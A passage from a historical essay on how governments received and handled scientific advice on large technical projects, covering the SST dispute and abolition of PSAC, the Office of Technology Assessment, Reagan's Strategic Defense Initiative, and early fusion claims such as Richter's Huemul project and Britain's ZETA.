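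Garwin's report played no part in these votes because it was still secret. Reuss had asked for it and the White House had refused, calling it advice prepared for the president. Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and a colleague from another environmental group then sued the president's science office under the Freedom of Information Act. In April 1971, weeks after Congress had ended the project, the appeals court ruled that the office was an agency under the act and that the report was one of its records. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide which parts the government could withhold. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) reports that the government released the report before the judge decided.

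The panel was probably right about the economics. The Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew well, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. Boeing's plane would have carried many more passengers, so the comparison is imperfect. Some of the opponents' warnings were less well founded. Train had emphasised the water vapour that the planes would release high in the atmosphere, but by 1974 researchers were more worried about nitrogen oxides.

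### Missile defence and the end of PSAC

The same scientists were also fighting the White House over an anti-ballistic missile system, which would fire interceptors at incoming nuclear missiles. In 1967 President Johnson met every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director. All but the serving research director opposed building the system. Johnson approved a light version against Chinese missiles anyway. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced it, he cited the scientists' opposition to a heavy system against Soviet missiles but did not mention that nearly all of them opposed the light one too, according to *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974).

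Garwin and Hans Bethe had published their technical objections before Nixon proposed his own version, Safeguard, in March 1969. Earlier that month, several former government science advisers had testified against Johnson's version, which was basically the same system. When the Pentagon's research director cited an advisory committee's report in support of Safeguard, one of its members, the physicist Sidney Drell, said the committee had not made the recommendations the director described. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* that much of the public debate over the SST had grown out of the missile dispute.

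On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it would disband PSAC and abolish both the science office and the post of science adviser. Some of the adviser's duties went to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*. In his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002), Stever confirms the usual explanation as an immediate reason for the decision, which is that current and former members and consultants had publicly opposed Nixon's programmes, above all missile defence and the SST. Disbanding the committee left former advisers free to testify but removed those who were still advising the president in private.

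### Who is entitled to the advice?

PSAC was meant to give the president a check on agencies that recommended their own projects, but it could do so only if he trusted its members. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with the result in the Soucie case, argued that officials need private advice because advisers who fear disclosure will be less frank. Voters hold the president responsible for the decision, whatever his staff recommended. A president who expects his advisers to testify against him may choose loyal ones or stop asking for advice, and Nixon's treatment of PSAC suggests that this danger was real.

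Wilkey also thought the lawsuit unnecessary, because Congress could ask any panel member about the SST as long as it didn't ask what that member had told the president. Garwin had shown that this could work, but it depends on experts being willing to speak, and most of those who had advised against the plane kept quiet. Congress heard mainly from the project's supporters until 1970, when Senator William Proxmire wrote to the officials' committee and every member except DuBridge replied that their views had not substantially changed.

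Chief Judge David Bazelon argued for disclosure in his opinion, reasoning that Congress had let President Kennedy set up the science office in 1962 because members expected better information from it, and that they could not judge a programme if the government withheld the facts. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Advisor's Dilemma*, add that advisers tend to overestimate the influence they will keep by staying silent. They think advisers should speak out publicly when a policy may threaten public health and welfare, or when officials misrepresent or suppress information that the public needs, but not over every disagreement.

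Both men wanted more scientists to take their concerns to the public, and they found that public information had influenced the outcome more than confidential advice in every dispute they studied. But they had chosen disputes that became national controversies, and private advice that succeeds is less likely to lead to one. They themselves reported that PSAC helped to persuade Eisenhower not to deploy a missile defence, and that Kennedy's advisers helped to persuade Kennedy not to deploy one either.

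Bazelon suggested a compromise that would let the government keep policy advice private but normally require it to release the facts. For the SST, that would have meant publishing the estimates of noise and cost while keeping the recommendation to stop private. Readers could probably have guessed the recommendation from the estimates, but Nixon could still have answered that he was weighing other factors. The remaining risk is that a president who cannot keep bad findings secret will not commission the study.

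### Congress's own advisers

Congress could avoid part of the problem by employing its own experts. The SST clearly showed the need for them, though members had been asking since at least 1963. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive's experts, in a speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that October. No president could withhold OTA's findings, and in the 1980s it published assessments of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

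Congress could still close OTA, and did so after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. They had promised to cut the legislature's staff, and OTA had about 200 employees and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Senate Republicans argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. The House first voted to give the service $15 million to do so, which would have saved only $7 million a year. A Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

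John Gibbons, who had run OTA for fourteen years, blamed its closure on hostility to science but also saw a practical weakness. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, a newspaper report, quotes him as saying, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." OTA's bipartisan board kept it from serving one party, but few members of Congress would fight for it. No other agency promptly replaced OTA, which weakens the claim that it duplicated their work. Congress did not direct its auditors to build up technology assessment until 2002. It never repealed the law that created OTA, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

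In 1972 Congress had also passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which formalised the system of outside experts who advise federal agencies. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) reports that President Trump's administration has dismissed hundreds of these experts since he returned to office in 2025. According to NPR, the journal Nature counted more than 100 science committees closed, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 150 in 2025 alone. The committees covered subjects from hospital infections to future NASA missions, and most had nothing to do with judging megaprojects.

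The White House said the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain why it closed particular ones. Redundancy was also the main argument against OTA, and some of the committees may well have duplicated others. Most of the people NPR interviewed were dismissed advisers or advocates for science, who could be expected to defend the committees. The committee on long COVID had fourteen members but never met, so nobody could have judged it by its work.

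## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

On 23 March 1983, at the end of a televised speech about the defence budget, President Reagan unexpectedly called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy Soviet ballistic missiles in flight. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars.

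In his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, Reagan (1983) called the task formidable and warned that it might not be finished by the end of the century. He promised only research, but told viewers, "I believe we can do it." He said he had carefully consulted his advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but accounts of the speech disagree about which advisers he consulted and what they told him.

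### The advice before the speech

Reagan had wanted a missile defence for years. In a memoir excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, his secretary of state, George Shultz, traces the idea to two events. In 1967 Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, briefed Reagan on defending against nuclear attack. In 1979 a general at the air defence command in Colorado told Reagan that the United States could track a Soviet missile but could not stop it.

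After Reagan became president, campaigners brought him proposals. Daniel Graham, a retired general, and Karl Bendetsen, a businessman, led a group called High Frontier, which included Teller and several of Reagan's friends. Graham wanted 432 satellites, each carrying 50 small interceptors, and said existing technology was good enough. Pentagon analysts called the technology "unencumbered by practical engineering considerations or the laws of physics", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012).

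Nixon had abolished PSAC, so Reagan had no comparable committee to examine such ideas. In spring 1982 his science adviser, George Keyworth, set up a panel of the White House Science Council to look at new military technology, including missile defence in space. Its chairman was Edward Frieman, a vice president of the defence contractor Science Applications, and Teller was a member. According to the SDI organisation's own history, *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), the panel thought technology was unlikely to offer Reagan any major new strategic option. It did recommend more study of Teller's favourite device, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and drew attention to a mirror that could correct for the way the atmosphere spreads a laser beam. The panel's work was the closest thing to a technical review before the speech, and its conclusions were lukewarm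 even though Teller took part.

Teller made his case to Reagan in person that September. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, the national security adviser, William Clark, attended as devil's advocate and undercut Teller with sceptical questions.

Other officials revived the idea because they had a political problem. By late 1982 four administrations had considered more than thirty ways of protecting the new MX missile from a Soviet first strike, and Congress was still refusing to pay for the latest one. Voters in eight states had backed a freeze on nuclear weapons. Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, wanted to "outflank" the freeze movement and have something to bargain with in arms talks. His colleague John Poindexter doubted that a missile defence would work but thought it was reasonable to investigate.

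Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, was also looking for a way out of the MX argument. Over lunch on 20 January 1983 he asked Teller whether the national laboratories could produce the necessary technology within twenty years, and Teller said they unquestionably could. Watkins had also heard classified briefings on related research, but it was after this lunch that he told his staff to prepare a five-minute case for missile defence. His panel of outside advisers supported the idea but urged caution, comparing the technical problem to the Apollo programme. The other chiefs adopted his position within days and recommended it to Reagan on 11 February. In Baucom's account of that meeting, nobody estimates the cost or the chance of success.

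### Who knew about the speech

McFarlane's staff then worked in secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Scramble* (1985) reports that Reagan avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's experts to reject the idea. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger learned the details only in March.

Accounts of Keyworth's role conflict. The Los Angeles Times reported that Reagan wrote the passage at Camp David after consulting only McFarlane and Keyworth. Bateman (2019), in *Revisiting the British reaction to Reagan's Star Wars*, writes that Reagan did not consult Keyworth at all. *How Reagan Became a Believer* says that the White House kept Keyworth out until five days before the speech, and McFarlane told Baucom that he brought Keyworth in late. These accounts are mostly consistent if Keyworth had known about the technology for a year but about the speech for only a few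 days. An early report, Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, says that Keyworth's panel told Reagan in early 1983 that missile defence seemed technically feasible. This is harder to accept, because Baucom, who interviewed Keyworth, describes a much less favourable verdict.

Reagan told the country that he had consulted the Joint Chiefs, but according to the Los Angeles Times, nobody asked them for advice about the speech. Shultz's account reconciles the two, saying that the chiefs supported the idea in February but were surprised by the timing of the announcement and the sweeping language of early drafts. They had endorsed more work on defence, not a promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Tarver and Spring (1989) complained in *Why America's Military Services Balk at the Strategic Defense Initiative* that military leaders did not firmly support the programme.

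Within 24 hours of Reagan's speech, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, asked her science adviser and the Ministry of Defence whether the idea was feasible. Bateman reports that the ministry thought the technology was out of reach in the near term and the Soviet Union could easily counter it. Reagan could have asked his own government the same question before he gave the speech.

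### The Fletcher panel

In June the Pentagon assembled more than fifty scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, who had run NASA in the 1970s. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense's public summary of their work, states in its preface that they were to identify the most promising approaches and describe "a technically feasible research and development program". According to the Pentagon's covering letter, they were also to assess whether the president's goal was feasible.

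The panel was not independent. Five of its members came from Science Applications and five from Livermore, the weapons laboratory where Teller worked. Others came from Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and Aerojet, and very few came from universities. At least six people from Keyworth's earlier panel took part, including Frieman, who led the group that reviewed the work. These organisations employed many of the people who knew the classified research. But *Assessing the President's Vision* (Hafner, 1985) reports that the panel had instructions not to embarrass the president, whatever it found.

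The engines of a long-range missile burn for only a few minutes, during what engineers call the boost phase. The missile then releases warheads and decoys, which coast through space before falling back into the atmosphere. The panel considered attacks with more than 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads. It wanted several layers of defence, each aimed at what the previous one missed. The boost phase mattered most because destroying a future missile then might prevent the release of tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys.

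The panel illustrated the value of layers with three that each let through 10% of their targets, and so together let through 0.1%, or 30 warheads out of 30,000. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which was as doubtful here as it had been for the four ways of making bomb material in 1942. If a fault in shared software made each layer miss half its targets, 3,750 warheads would arrive. Hafner points out that the 0.1% was only an illustration, and that the panel's classified report is said to have called a defence that good "not technically credible".

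The panel's formal conclusions were modest. It found that new technologies justified "a major technology development effort", but that the critical problems would probably need ten to twenty years of research. It also concluded that nobody could make an informed decision about developing a system before the end of the decade. It said that ways to protect the system's satellites from attack "remain to be worked out".

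The officials who passed these conclusions on made them sound stronger. The covering letter from the office of Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, gives the principal finding as "great promise for achieving the President's goal of eliminating the threat of ballistic missiles". Fletcher told Congress that the panel had reached its conclusion "by taking an optimistic view". Weinberger's report, in the passage Hafner quotes, omits that condition and says "a robust BMD [ballistic missile defence] system can be made to work eventually". DeLauer later told the Los Angeles Times that "those of us who knew what was really going on couldn't support" the idea of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

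The panel was partly to blame. It ended its public summary with Reagan's phrase, writing that scientists "may indeed" give the country the means of making the missile threat "impotent and obsolete". Anyone who read only the first and last pages would have come away much more hopeful than the technical sections justify.

A second panel, under the strategist Fred Hoffman, studied what a defence would be for. It calculated that four layers, each stopping half the warheads that reached it, would stop 94% of an attack. Of 5,000 warheads, 300 would still get through, enough to destroy a very large part of American cities. The panel therefore recommended starting with partial defences, first for Europe and then for important military targets in the United States. Pentagon supervisors discouraged the two panels from coordinating. The engineers did not know what level of protection the strategists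 needed, and the strategists did not know what the engineers could offer.

### A plan is not a forecast

The Fletcher panel was asked for a research plan rather than a judgement on whether the goal could be met. It thought that the defence would need about ten million lines of software that worked "reliably, safely, and predictably". That requirement might be a reason to expect failure in a feasibility assessment, but a planner can treat it, like any other hard problem, as another project to fund.

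A real assessment would have set a target, such as letting through no more than 100 of 10,000 warheads. It would have estimated the chance of meeting that target by a certain date and named a result that would count as evidence against meeting it. In 1941 Vannevar Bush kept asking about uranium until he had an answer about a bomb, but nobody pursued the question of missile defense that way for Reagan.

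Paul Nitze of the State Department later supplied better criteria, which *SDI* described in Physics Today in January 1987. A defence had to survive an attack on itself, and overwhelming it had to cost the Soviet Union more than maintaining it cost the United States. Both criteria are testable, at least in principle, but the programme was already spending billions by then.

The budget was also poorly supported. In December 1983 Physics Today reported that Weinberger had recommended the most expensive of the Fletcher panel's options, at $2.6 billion for the 1985 fiscal year. Missile defence research had received $700 million in 1983. The administration later planned to spend $26 billion over five years. DeLauer told the Los Angeles Times that he had made that number up when a senator kept pressing him for one, by starting at $2.4 billion and adding 20 to 25% a year. Even at 25% growth, the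 five-year total would be slightly under $20 billion.

### What a laser would have to do

The American Physical Society carried out the most thorough outside study of beam weapons. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group, which included scientists from the weapons laboratories and had access to classified information that most outside critics lacked. The group compared what each device had achieved with what a weapon would need, and the society published the results in April 1987 after a long security review.

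In 1987, an American Physical Society study group found that every candidate for a directed-energy weapon against ballistic missiles fell short by a factor of at least 100 in power, beam quality or both. Chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power with acceptable beam quality. Excimer lasers, which fire short pulses, needed about 10,000 times more energy per pulse. Scientists still had to confirm much of the basic physics of the X-ray laser. The group thought it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

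A calculation shows why power was such a problem. Even a perfect laser beam spreads out, because light waves bend at the edge of the mirror. The angle from the centre of the beam to the edge of its bright spot is 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror. Take a chemical laser with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a 10-metre mirror, which is four times as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's:

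- The angle is 1.22 × 0.0000027 ÷ 10, or about 0.33 millionths of a radian.
- At 2,000 kilometres, that gives a spot with a radius of 0.66 metres. It is 1.3 metres across and covers about 13,600 square centimetres.
- Suppose the laser produces 25 megawatts. About 84% of the light falls inside the spot, which gives an average of 1,500 watts per square centimetre.
- Suppose the missile has a protective coating that can absorb 10,000 joules per square centimetre before it fails. The laser must then stay on it for about six and a half seconds.

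The middle of the laser spot heats faster than the average, so a real missile might fail sooner, but an imperfect mirror or a shaking beam would slow the heating. With a hundredth of the power, the laser would need about eleven minutes per missile, and the missile's engines would have stopped long before then.

Even at 25 megawatts, stopping a large attack would take many lasers. Destroying 3,000 missiles at six and a half seconds each takes 19,500 seconds of laser time. If the boost phase lasts five minutes, at least 65 lasers must be within range at once, even if they take no time to turn from one target to the next. Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over the Soviet Union, so most of them would be out of range at any moment. If a tenth were in range, the United States would need 650. The Soviet Union could raise that number by building missiles that burned out faster. Doubling the width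 of the mirror would cut the time per missile to a quarter, but the mirror would have to be 20 metres wide and nearly perfect.

The Pentagon's SDI office called the physicists' conclusions too pessimistic. The study was also limited because it did not cover interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, which the office was already moving towards. Physics Today reported that by January 1987 the office had shelved space-based lasers and cut back several other beam weapons after Congress reduced its budget. That shift makes it hard to dismiss the physicists as hostile outsiders.

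Congress also had advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In April 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had studied the classified work for OTA, wrote that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy or public expectations. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had other experts review it and then refused. In a fuller report in 1985, OTA concluded that the value of a defence would depend heavily on how the Soviet Union responded. In 1988 it examined whether the satellites would survive and whether the software would work, and judged that there was a significant chance the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

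### The software dispute

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the SDI office on computing. He told the Los Angeles Times that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Money and politics don't easily explain his decision, since the job paid $1,000 a day and he had no objection to weapons work and kept advising the navy.

Parnas thought the main difficulty was that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Programmers normally find and fix a program's worst mistakes after people start using it. The first full test of a missile defence would be a nuclear war lasting perhaps half an hour, against an enemy trying to behave in ways the programmers had not expected. The designers could not know exactly what weapons, decoys and tactics the enemy would use.

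The remaining members of the panel, known as the Eastport group, reported that December. They thought suitable software was possible, but they sharply criticised the proposed designs because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software until later. The group wanted a looser design in which each part could operate largely on its own, so that engineers could test the parts separately and one failure would not disable everything. Other defenders pointed to the telephone network, which keeps working despite thousands of faults.

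Parnas replied that the parts would still have to share information about targets, so a loose design would only move the problem elsewhere. The telephone comparison is also weak, because engineers learn about faults from millions of calls a day and nobody is trying to destroy the network. But the Eastport group was right that software can contain errors and still be useful. Physics Today reported in 1987 that a panel of leading programmers thought error-free software for such a system was virtually impossible, and few people on either side would have disagreed.

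The two sides differed over how much failure the system could tolerate, which depends on its purpose. A defence of missile silos could let through half of an attack and still leave the United States able to retaliate, but a defence of cities could fail disastrously if it let through even 1%. The Eastport group's argument works much better for defending silos, but Reagan had offered the public a defence of cities.

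### The X-ray laser

Teller's X-ray laser would be powered by a nuclear explosion and would have to fire in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. If it worked, one small device might destroy many missiles at once. Livermore tested the idea underground in Nevada. The Fletcher panel wanted rapid work on a system for aiming the laser, although Keyworth said publicly in October 1983 that nuclear weapons would have no critical role in the defence.

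Roy Woodruff managed Livermore's nuclear weapons programme, including the laser. In December 1983, days after a test, Teller wrote to Keyworth that the laser was ready to move into engineering. Woodruff considered this badly misleading because his scientists were still trying to establish the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it.

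A year later Teller wrote to McFarlane and Nitze about a far more powerful version. He suggested that a single device the size of a desk might destroy all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, if they were all launched within its view. Nobody had built such a device. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel blocked that too. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, questioned whether faulty instruments had made the beam in earlier tests look brighter than it was. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985.

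Teller had been right before about a weapon that many colleagues doubted, but officials in Washington could not tell whether his letters described laboratory results or his hopes for them. The person whose job was to know the difference had explained it in letters of his own, but those letters never left the laboratory. It would have helped to have a rule that when a laboratory's senior figure writes to a national leader about a programme, the person running it can send a separate assessment. Watkins had relied on Teller's assurances in January 1983 without any such check.

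By 1987, Physics Today reported, the X-ray laser had begun to look less attractive. Livermore never produced a weapon from it.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of SDI reply that it was only a research programme, so nobody needed to know in advance whether a defence would work. Gerold Yonas, the programme's chief scientist, described it in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) as research to find out whether missile defence was feasible. He also told the Los Angeles Times that nobody believed in a completely leakproof defence.

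The Fletcher panel had made a good case for such research, but other officials told the public something else. In 1985 Reagan told visitors that SDI might soon protect the country from missiles "just as a roof protects us from the rain", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some supporters wanted to start building almost at once. In December 1986 a panel of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, claimed that ground-based interceptors could stop more than 90% of 10,000 warheads by 1994 if the government decided in 1987 to deploy them. Even if that was right, up to 1,000 warheads could have got through. The panel estimated that an initial system would cost $54 billion.

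A different defence is that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into making concessions. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the talks ended without a deal. In a 1993 article, two former directors of the programme, James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, quote former Soviet officials who said that SDI had hastened the end of the Cold War.

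Gorbachev clearly worried about SDI, but it is much harder to show that the programme caused his concessions. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble anyway, and Bateman thinks this contributed more to the arms agreements. Soviet scientists also described much cheaper countermeasures, such as extra decoys and faster-burning missiles. Even Yonas doubted that SDI caused the concessions. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he compares the idea to "trying to knock over a Sumo wrestler with a feather", because the programme had so few technical achievements by 1986.

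If SDI worked as a bluff, it did so whether or not anyone could build the defence. That may have made it good diplomacy, but it does not make the technical advice any better. Bluffing would also have given the administration a reason to hide pessimistic assessments from the American public, since the Soviet government would read them too. Congress would then have had to vote on the programme without knowing whether officials believed what they said about it.

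### What the money bought

The United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993 without producing a working defence of the country. Roughly a quarter of the money went to sensors, a quarter to interceptors and slightly less to beam weapons.

Abrahamson and Cooper argue that the government would have spent about as much on the same technologies without SDI. This is only partly convincing. According to Physics Today, the government had planned before Reagan's speech to spend $6.4 billion on missile defence from 1985 to 1987. Congress provided $8.3 billion, about 30% more. Abrahamson and Cooper are more convincing when they say that most of the money was not new, and their argument makes it harder to credit SDI with every advance that the money produced.

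Weinberger later said that the first phase could have been in place by 1993 if Congress had provided enough money. Congress gave the programme 70 to 80% of what Reagan requested for its first five years. That shortfall would certainly have slowed it down, but the designers were also still changing their minds about what to build. Their plans moved from lasers to large satellites full of interceptors, and then to Brilliant Pebbles, perhaps several thousand small interceptors that would each orbit separately.

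The Soviet threat faded before the work was complete. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defending against limited attacks and shorter-range missiles. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the programme, cancelled Brilliant Pebbles and declared the Star Wars era over.

Some of SDI's work contributed to later missile defences. By 2012 the United States had ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California and others on navy ships. The army had begun some of this research before SDI, and an experimental army vehicle hit a dummy warhead in June 1984, two months after the SDI organisation opened. The interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop a small attack, such as a few missiles from North Korea. This is much closer to the partial defences that the Hoffman panel recommended than to what Reagan described in 1983.

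## Fusion energy, 1951 to today

Governments have paid for fusion research since the early 1950s and still have no fusion power station. Yet a fusion power station, unlike a missile defence, does not have to work against an enemy, and nobody doubts the basic physics, because fusion powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb.

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a cloud of loose electrons and nuclei, which would cool at once if it touched a wall. Most machines hold the plasma in place with magnets, often in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel fuses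 before it flies apart.

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) defines scientific break-even as the point where fusion releases as much power as it takes to heat and confine the plasma. Whether a machine reaches that point depends mainly on the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat. Researchers can measure all three, so they can tell how far a machine is from break-even.

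A power station has to do much better than break even. Suppose a machine's heaters draw 100 megawatts of electricity and deliver half of it to the plasma as heat. At break-even, fusion releases as much heat as the plasma receives, adding another 50 megawatts. If turbines turn 40% of the combined heat into electricity, the plant generates 40 megawatts, less than half of what its heaters use. To cover the heaters' use, fusion must release 200 megawatts, four times the heat delivered to the plasma. At ten times, the plant has 120 megawatts left over to run its magnets and pumps and to sell. The owner must also keep it running for months at a time, make more tritium, replace parts that the neutrons damage, and charge a price that customers will pay.

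### Perón's reactor

In August 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, offered President Juan Perón of Argentina a fusion reactor that would supply unlimited power. Perón later said that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" to him in half an hour. An aircraft designer had introduced Richter, and no physicist checked the proposal. Perón had purged the universities, which lost more than a thousand professors, and he and the country's remaining physicists distrusted each other.

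Perón gave Richter a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in a lake in the Andes. He also gave him "a blank check", according to *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*, a reader's letter in Physics Today. The letter puts the cost at $300 million or more in mid-1950s dollars. That figure probably comes from confusing old dollars with modern ones. An estimate from the time was about $15 million, and *Proyecto Huemul*, on the website of the international fusion project ITER, gives a figure close to €250 million in modern money.

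Richter passed an electric arc through hydrogen and lithium, and on 16 February 1951 he claimed to have achieved fusion. A week later a technician suggested that a tilted photographic plate in the instrument might have caused a false temperature reading. Richter refused to repeat the experiment and had the reactor taken apart. On 24 March Perón publicly announced the result and promised to sell energy in containers the size of a milk bottle.

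Foreign physicists were immediately sceptical. Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported that few in the United States had heard of Richter, and that a former professor vaguely remembered him as a so-so student. This was weak evidence against his claim. A better reason for doubt was that Richter had explained how he measured the temperature but not what it was.

The government investigated the project after it had funded and announced it. Puglisi, in an article on the website of Argentina's naval officers' association, writes that Colonel González, who oversaw the project, formed a panel of professors and engineers, who expressed serious doubts. González resigned in 1952 after a quarrel with Richter. His successor, a navy captain, persuaded Perón to send a committee of five to the island. It included José Balseiro, a young physicist called back from England, and Mario Bancora, an electrical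 engineer. Richter demonstrated his machine to them over four days that September.

The committee checked the claim in several ways:

- Balseiro compared temperatures. Fusion would have needed about 40 million degrees, and an electric arc like Richter's could reach 100,000 at most.
- Richter's radiation counters jumped whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in the machine. The committee had brought its own detectors, which showed little activity throughout.
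- Bancora recognised the apparatus as a "singing arc", a device about fifty years old that early radio engineers had used. Its electrical disturbances and ultraviolet light could set off a Geiger counter. Adding hydrogen raised the frequency of the arc, which explained why the counters then responded more strongly.
- Bancora built a similar arc in his own laboratory. A recorder connected to a Geiger counter a metre and a half away gave the same result, without any fusion.

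Luzuriaga (2005) translates the key passages of Bancora's report in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*. To check Richter's claim, the reviewers only had to ask whether the same readings would appear if he was wrong, which did not require knowing how to build a fusion reactor. Perón let Richter reply and had two more physicists examine both sides, and they agreed with the committee. In November soldiers occupied the island and found that many of the instruments were not connected.

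Luzuriaga thinks Richter was deluded, and that secrecy and the physicists' distrust of the government protected him from earlier scrutiny. Many Argentine accounts call him a con man. The tests would have exposed an honest mistake just as well as a fraud.

The false claim also helped start serious research. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, read about Huemul and saw that Richter's arc could not heat the gas enough. He began to think about what could, and used the publicity to get a hearing from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him $50,000 for an experiment.

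### ZETA

Britain made a more respectable mistake. In August 1957 scientists at Harwell, the government's atomic research laboratory, switched on ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. When they filled it with deuterium, it produced about a million neutrons per pulse. Fusion produces neutrons, and the scientists estimated from the plasma's light that its temperature was 1 to 5 million degrees. The number of neutrons expected from fusion at that temperature was within a factor of two of the number they saw.

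But neutrons can also come from an unstable plasma, in which strong electric fields drive some nuclei into others. That process could not lead to a power station. Harwell's scientists knew this because the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had visited in 1956 and told them that his colleagues had misinterpreted neutrons in the same way.

Harwell's director, the Nobel laureate John Cockcroft, mentioned the problem when he presented the results to the press in January 1958. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes 400 reporters demanding a clearer answer, until Cockcroft said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The next day's headlines left out his uncertainty. Even the journal Nature announced "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction" in an editorial that Austin quotes. Hansard (1958), the record of Parliament, shows that a member asked the government for a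 simple explanation of Harwell's "successful experiment" four days after the press conference.

Spitzer had visited ZETA and calculated that the plasma could not have become so hot in so short a time. Another American group worked out the temperature in similar machines from how well the plasma conducted electricity, and got about a tenth of the temperature inferred from the neutrons. Basil Rose, who worked on another project in the same building, carried out the decisive test with a detector that could track neutrons. Hot plasma should send them out equally in all directions. Rose found that more went one way than the other, and that this direction reversed when he had the current reversed. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

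Rose could have made the measurement before the press conference. R. S. Pease, who later directed Britain's fusion laboratory, wrote in the foreword to *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) that "the excitement of the research overrode the judgement of the commanders". Still, scientists corrected the mistake within four months of the announcement, whereas Argentina took eighteen months. Harwell had published its results and let rivals inspect the machine. Britain had also announced a $14 million successor, but dropped it in 1959 before building it.

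Ten years later Soviet scientists reported about 10 million degrees in a tokamak called T-3. With ZETA in mind, many foreigners doubted them, so Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited British physicists to Moscow to measure the temperature themselves. They brought a laser method that Harwell's scientists had developed partly on ZETA, and in 1969 they confirmed the claim. Laboratories around the world then started building tokamaks. Rivals had checked the result with their own instruments before other governments spent money on it.

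### Dates with budgets attached

The oil crisis of 1973 made American politicians more interested in fusion, and they wanted to know when it would be ready. In 1976 ERDA answered that this depended on what they would pay. It described five possible programmes, which it called Logics:

| Programme | How the government would pay | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of research funding | Perhaps never |
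| Logic II | Slow growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Ample but limited funding | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Enough that money is a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request, immediately | Around 1990 |

ERDA estimated that the total cost from 1978 until the startup of the first demonstration reactor would be about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or more than $70 billion today. Making the dates conditional was sensible, because a single date would have hidden that Congress controlled one of the main causes of delay.

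However, ERDA's own fusion division wrote the study, with suggestions from the laboratories and companies that would receive the money. It gave earlier dates for larger budgets but no probabilities, so a member of Congress could not tell from it how likely the reactor was to work. ERDA acknowledged that a faster programme might be riskier, or might be less risky because it could try more things at once, and wrote that it could not quantify the net effect.

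In 1980 Representative Mike McCormack proposed a law to speed up the programme. His first bill would have required a large engineering test machine by 1987. Physics Today reported that November that the Department of Energy, which had replaced ERDA, had called the bill unrealistically ambitious. The objection was notable because agencies rarely argue against being told to do more. The department asked a panel led by Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories how fast the programme should move. The panel thought researchers were ready to start on the engineering and favoured roughly doubling the budget over several years.

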